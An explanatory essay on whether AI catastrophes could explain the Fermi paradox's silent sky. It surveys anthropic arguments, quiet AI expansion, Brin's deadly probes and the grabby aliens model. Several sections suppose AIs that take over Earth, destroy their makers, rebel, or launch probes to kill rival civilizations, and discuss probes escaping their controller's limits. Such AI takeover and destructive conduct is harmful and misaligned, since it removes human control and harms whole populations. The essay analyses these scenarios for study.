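In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a user called Shmi argues from two rules of thumb: humanity is probably not special, and trends tend to continue. If AI keeps improving until it takes the Earth for its own purposes, the same trend should eventually lead it to do things visible across space, such as dimming its star. If this can happen here, it has probably happened in countless other places, yet we see no sign of it. Shmi concludes that something stops growth before it becomes visible, and that we have good reason to worry about the Great Filter but not about a conventional AI takeover.

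One commenter objects that Shmi counts the absence of AIs that destroyed their makers but ignores the absence of civilizations that survived AI. The commenter asks whether Shmi thinks destructive AIs would be more likely to expand than surviving civilizations, that is, whether m is larger than g in the model. The commenter also shows that one could use the silence to argue the opposite: some civilizations must have wanted to expand, none did, so something destroys them, and it may well be AI. The commenter thinks both arguments are unsound and that we should instead conclude that other star systems are less like ours than we assumed.

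Shmi replies that this would make us unique and asks why we should be. An early filter is one possible answer. If life almost never begins, any species that can ask the question will be on one of the rare planets where it did.

Even if we accept that civilizations are common, Shmi's conclusion doesn't follow. Silence would then imply that e is very small, so neither our AIs nor our descendants are likely to expand visibly. This is a reason to expect our future to be smaller, but it doesn't suggest we are any safer. By Shmi's estimate, the limit on growth could lie anywhere up to five to seven orders of magnitude above humanity's present energy use, and an AI might be able to take control of the Earth with no more energy than we already use. Another commenter adds that even if our future is bounded, we would rather keep it than lose it to an AI before the limit takes effect. Shmi thinks an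 AI is unlikely to take over the Earth and then happen to stop. That may be right, but if something stops all growth, as Shmi proposes, it would stop the AI too.

### Grace's anthropic argument

Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) also gives an argument that points towards doom. It starts from the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that, other things being equal, we should think a possible world more likely the more observers like us it contains. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with simple life, and only one produces an expanding civilization. If the filter is early, one planet reaches our stage and expands. If it is late, all 1,000 reach our stage and 999 then fail. The late-filter world has 1,000 times as many civilizations in our position, so if the two worlds seemed equally likely at first, SIA makes the late filter 1,000 times as likely as the early one. Our chance of getting through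 would then be only about 1 in 500, half of which comes from the small possibility that the filter is early. Hanson, in *Very Bad News*, accepted the argument and wrote that "given a great filter, self-indication implies doom".

The argument raises the probability of every late filter, so the doom need not come from AI. An AI that expands visibly isn't a late filter, and Grace's two arguments together count against that outcome. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, which removes the main reason for treating silence as weak evidence. If there are many civilizations and the sky is still silent, e must be tiny. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore worry more about disasters that leave nothing behind and less about an AI that takes over the galaxy. They should also be more pessimistic about human expansion.

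Kipping reaches a different result from the same assumption. If civilizations like ours appear in proportion to the rate λ at which expansions begin, the number of them in unfilled space is proportional to λexp(−kλ). This is largest when kλ = 1, at which point about 63 percent of the universe is already full. The results differ because Kipping in effect fixes the fraction of civilizations that expand and varies the number of civilizations. If that fraction can also vary, SIA favours the smallest possible fraction, since more civilizations can then arise before expansion crowds them out. This brings back Grace's conclusion.

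*SIA won't doom you*, one of several replies to Grace, objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and what we should expect to see depends on its age. For example, a species that arose very early would see an empty sky wherever the filter lay.

Rejecting SIA may not help. Under its best-known rival, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers. If most civilizations at our stage went on to fill galaxies, nearly all observers would live after the expansion, so finding ourselves before it would be surprising. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Katja Grace, she found in her later thesis that both assumptions imply larger future filters than we would otherwise expect.

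The possibility that we live in a computer simulation is a more serious problem for the argument, because SIA counts simulated observers too. One civilization that gets through the filter could simulate more observers like us than existed in all the civilizations that failed. SIA would then favour worlds in which at least one civilization survived long enough to run those simulations.

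## AI disasters that might leave no visible trace

An AI that kills its makers and then fills the galaxy should be visible, so it can't explain why we see no sign of aliens. An AI disaster could explain this only if it left nothing for us to see. That might happen in four ways: the AI dies with its makers or never leaves its home system, it spreads without producing signs our telescopes can detect, it destroys young civilizations before anyone notices them, or it expands so fast that its light reaches us only shortly before the AI itself.

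### The AI dies or stays at home

The simplest case is a disaster that AI makes possible but doesn't survive. One example is the war between AI-controlled weapons that Garrett describes. Another would be a plague, if someone used AI to design the pathogen while machines still depended on people to keep them running. After the last person died, the computers would keep working only until the fuel ran out or the parts failed.

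An AI disaster might leave no visible trace if AI helped kill everyone before machines could maintain themselves. There is some reason to expect every civilization to go through a period when this could happen, because making a pathogen takes a laboratory, while self-sufficient machines need a whole industrial economy. But facing the same danger doesn't mean that every civilization would die from it. If a thousand civilizations each had a 1 in 1,400 chance of surviving this period, the chance that none survived would be only about even.

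*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that civilizations could die out without violence, through low birth rates. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. In Dougan's model, it settles at about 1.35, and the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falls to 10,000 around the year 3000. Dougan expects the same of intelligent species elsewhere, since they too would have no predators, keep their infants alive with medicine, invent contraception and find other things to do with comfortable lives. AI makes the decline harder to reverse. If a shrinking population made life worse, people might want more children again, but machines would keep living standards up.

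Dougan then has to explain why the machines don't colonize the galaxy themselves, and proposes that they never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop when nobody is left to need them. Dougan also takes the absence of machine colonists as a sign that machines don't become conscious.

Exceptions are a problem for the argument at both stages. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that keeps growing by 1 percent a year after 2084. By the year 3000, when Dougan expects humanity to be nearly extinct, that group would number more than 9 billion. A machine needs instructions, energy and materials to copy itself, but it is hard to see why it would need consciousness. A commenter called turchin made the related point, under Raiden's LessWrong post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), that an AI may halt for many reasons but may have made self-replicating probes first.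 The AI's makers could also build such probes before they died out.

In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed a "rationality filter" that would keep civilizations at home without harming them. Popov wrote in Russian, and the mathematical economist Sergey Ivliev summarizes the proposal in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. In Popov's argument, civilizations hand more strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to steer, and the AI drops plans to settle the galaxy if people wanted to do so mainly for prestige or romance.

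Rationality is a better candidate for a shared cause than a taste for contemplation, since civilizations everywhere may face strong pressure to hand decisions to whatever makes them best. But rationality determines how well an AI pursues its goals, not which goals it has. Ivliev expresses the reply as an inequality. Sending backups to other stars is rational if pV > c, where V is the value a civilization places on its survival and knowledge, p is the probability per billion years of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, and c is the share of the civilization's energy budget that the backups would use.

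Sending a probe would take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collector near the Earth in nine hours. For a civilization using 10^16 watts, the low end of the range Ivliev considers, launching one such probe a year would take about one part in 7 billion of its energy. An AI would have to care almost nothing about the distant future to consider that too much. Some AIs might be like that, for example one whose goal concerns a single factory over the next fifty years, but Popov's explanation works only if all of them are.

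### The AI spreads quietly

Ivliev expects a civilization to begin expanding once it reaches what the paper calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. At this threshold, AI can design, run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet without continuous help from living beings or supplies from home. The civilization must also be able to launch probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point, and calls the estimate heuristic.

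A civilization past the threshold could send one probe a year to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years, and finish in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, they would number between a million and a billion within a few million years. None would need to be large. A 10-kilogram archive around another star protects a civilization's knowledge as well as a million-ton one, and a small observatory can study a living world without disturbing it. Enclosing a star in solar collectors would provide far more energy, but an AI whose main goal is to keep backups has little use for it. Ivliev adds that a cautious AI would limit how far its probes could copy themselves, because runaway copying would endanger the AI too.

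Tomaswick (2026), in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, takes this to mean that successful civilizations may exist but be quiet. Ivliev's main conclusion, however, is that no old civilization past the threshold arose close enough to reach us, because the hidden-probe explanation would require every such civilization to stay below our detection limits and avoid all large-scale use of resources. Ivliev rejects universal non-expansion for the same reason, since civilizations needn't share values and one old exception could seed a large region. On this account, the difficulty of reaching the threshold explains the empty solar system, while quietness explains only why we might also miss expansions further away.

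But if AIs' values differ enough that some would probably leave home, some would probably also use a lot of energy. A few small probes are enough for backups and observation, but an AI that wanted to compute as much as possible, or to make as many of something as possible, would keep finding uses for more energy. Searches for waste heat have found no obvious case of a galaxy where someone uses most of the starlight, so all such AIs would have to be absent or restrained.

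Even a single AI would have to keep control of its probes. Ivliev assumes that it could shut down any of them, but an order to a probe 50,000 light-years away takes 50,000 years to arrive. If each of a billion probes had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping its limits, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would escape. Good error correction might make the chance per probe far smaller, so this objection is weaker than the one about goals.

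The first AI to place probes throughout a galaxy could use them to stop later arrivals from building anything conspicuous. Only the first AI in that galaxy would then need to prefer staying quiet.

### Deadly probes

Brin's "Deadly Probes", which destroy anyone whose radio signals they pick up, are a violent version of this arrangement. A misaligned AI might build such probes to remove competitors while they are still weak.

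One exception is usually enough to defeat an explanation of the silence, but this explanation requires only one civilization to launch deadly probes. If each civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent among 1,000 civilizations and 99.995 percent among 10,000. The probes then silence all the others, however careful those civilizations are with their own AI, so this is a hard explanation in Ćirković's terms.

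Our survival is a problem for this explanation. The Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen, a sign of life, for more than 2 billion years, so the probes can't be attacking every planet with life on it. They might wait for signs of technology, such as the strong radio signals we have been leaking for about 90 years. A probe *d* light-years away that travels at a tenth of the speed of light would detect these signals after *d* years and need another 10*d* years to get here. Any listening probe within about 8 light-years should therefore have arrived by now, but only a handful of star systems are that close.

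Probes further away could still be coming, but to silence everyone they can't be much further. If we reach Ivliev's threshold in 50 to 200 years, that will be 140 to 290 years after our first strong signals. To get here before then, a probe would have to start within about 13 to 26 light-years of us. So the probes have to be sparse enough to have spared us so far and dense enough that civilizations like ours rarely escape. That is possible, but the range is narrow, and the designer of such a system would have good reason to put a probe around every star.

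Another possibility is that the probes have failed in our neighbourhood and we exist because they did, since observers can only find themselves in places the probes missed. But if there are many such places, some of the civilizations in them should have had time to expand visibly.

The hypothesis also has to explain why we see no sign of whoever built the probes. An AI able to fill the galaxy with weapons could have filled it with solar collectors. It must have chosen not to, or its own weapons must have destroyed it.

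In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Berezin (2018) reaches a similar result without assuming hostile intent. Berezin proposes that the first life capable of interstellar travel destroys all its competitors simply by expanding. It probably wouldn't notice them, much as a construction crew demolishes an anthill because the crew has no incentive to protect it. Individuals might try to avoid doing harm, but their self-replicating probes probably wouldn't. Berezin counts AIs that have rebelled against their makers as a form of life, and says that one of them could fill our supercluster, a region of many thousands of galaxies, and turn every solar system in it into a supercomputer.

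Sagan and Newman argued in the 1980s that intelligent species would foresee this danger, limit their own growth and try to destroy anyone who didn't. Berezin again replies with the non-exclusivity argument, saying that restraint is not stable because one bad actor is enough to upset it and nobody can prevent one from appearing somewhere.

Berezin argues that we have survived because we are first. The first civilization to expand would prevent any later one from arising, so only the first can ask why it survived. We would then most likely destroy everyone else and be the last to leave, a future Berezin considers worse than extinction.

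But this reasoning doesn't explain why the first civilization took so long to appear. If civilizations were common, the first in our galaxy should have arisen billions of years ago, so an observer who is first should find the galaxy young. The expansion in Berezin's explanation would also be easy to see. Being first in our region would explain why nobody has turned the Sun into a supercomputer, but we should still see other regions where somebody has done this to the stars, unless their light has only just begun to reach us.

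### Expansion near the speed of light

If an AI a billion light-years away started to expand at 99 percent of the speed of light, light from the start of the expansion would take a billion years to reach Earth, and the expanding front would take 1.01 billion. Observers on Earth could see it coming for only about 10 million years, the last 1 percent of its journey. At half the speed of light, the warning would last a billion years.

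Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson built this effect into their "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Grabby, or loud, civilizations, which would include an expanding AI, spread at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent species like us from arising there.

The model tries to explain why we appeared so early. If evolution has to pass *n* very improbable steps to produce a species like ours, the chance that it has done so by time *t* grows as t^n. Planets that stay habitable for much longer than the Earth would then have far better odds, and nearly all advanced life should appear long after today. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because no new civilizations can arise once loud ones have filled the universe. They estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth,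 set the rate at which loud civilizations appear by assuming that today is a typical time for one to appear, and infer how fast they expand from our not seeing any. They find that loud civilizations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

Half the universe could be full while our sky looks empty, because of the same observer selection effect as in Kipping's model. We had to arise outside the filled regions, so the only expansions we could see are those whose light has reached us but whose front has not. Expansions that began a time *t* ago are visible if they started within a distance *ct*, and have already reached us if they started within *vt*, where *v* is the speed of the front. The ratio of the second volume to the first is (v/c)³. At 99 percent of the speed of light, 97 percent of the expansions whose light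 has reached us would have reached us too, and only 3 percent would be visible on their way. At half the speed of light, 87.5 percent would be visible on their way.

If expansions start independently and half of all space is full, someone in the empty half sees no expansion with probability 0.5^((c/v)³ − 1).

| Speed of the front (fraction of light speed) | Warning time from a billion light-years away | Chance of an empty sky if half the universe is full |
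| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 10 million years | 98% |
| 0.9 | 110 million years | 77% |
| 0.8 | 250 million years | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1 billion years | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 9 billion years | effectively zero |

Slow fronts should therefore be easy to see. Halfway through its billion-year warning period, a front that started a billion light-years away and moved at half the speed of light would cover a patch of sky about 37 degrees across, more than 70 times the width of the full Moon. This figure ignores the expansion of the universe. Both it and the table also assume that the AI changes the galaxies it occupies in ways we can detect, an assumption Ivliev objects to in the grabby aliens model. If we can't detect the AI's expansion, an empty sky is much weaker evidence of how fast it moves.

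An AI would have good reason to expand this fast if it wanted as much of the universe as possible, since rivals may be expanding too and distant galaxies are receding out of reach. Launching Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe at 99 percent of the speed of light would take about 120,000 times as much energy as launching it at 1 percent, but a civilization using 10^16 watts produces enough for the faster launch in about nine minutes.

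Stopping is harder. For a rocket with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, braking from 80 percent of the speed of light takes about 59,000 tons of fuel per ton of payload, and braking from 99 percent takes about 300 billion. An AI might find another way to brake, but it could also travel at only 80 percent, and at that speed the sky would still be empty about half the time.

But the selection effect can't hide a crowded universe. If civilizations expand at 99 percent of the speed of light, there could be about 23 expansions in our past whose light has had time to reach us, and an observer in unfilled space would still have an even chance of seeing none. But only about one place in 7 billion would remain unfilled by now, so nearly all species like ours would have arisen much earlier. Speed also doesn't explain the silence of our galaxy, which an expansion front could cross in little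 more than 100,000 years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 turn loud, in which case something other than speed would have to stop the rest.

### Which needs the fewest coincidences?

The explanation that AIs expand at close to the speed of light requires the fewest AIs to behave alike. If expanding civilizations have filled half the universe and their fronts move at 80 to 99 percent of the speed of light, we should expect only about one expansion to have started near enough for its light to have reached us by now. So only about one AI has to have expanded that fast. The number is this low because we are assuming that expanding civilizations are extremely rare.

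Deadly probes come second. They require four coincidences: one AI has to launch them, that AI has to leave no visible works of its own, the copies have to keep functioning for perhaps billions of years, and the nearest working probe has to be far enough away to have missed us. The number of coincidences stays the same whether our galaxy has produced ten civilizations or ten million. Other galaxies would need their own probes, unless the first ones can travel between galaxies.

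Quiet expansion requires one coincidence per galaxy if the first AI there restrains all the others. Otherwise, it requires one for every AI that expands. The scenario in which the AI dies or stays at home ranks last because it requires a separate coincidence for every civilization that builds AI. Each of these coincidences would be more likely if civilizations commonly went through a period before their machines became self-sufficient, or commonly handed decisions to AI, but all of them would still have to happen.
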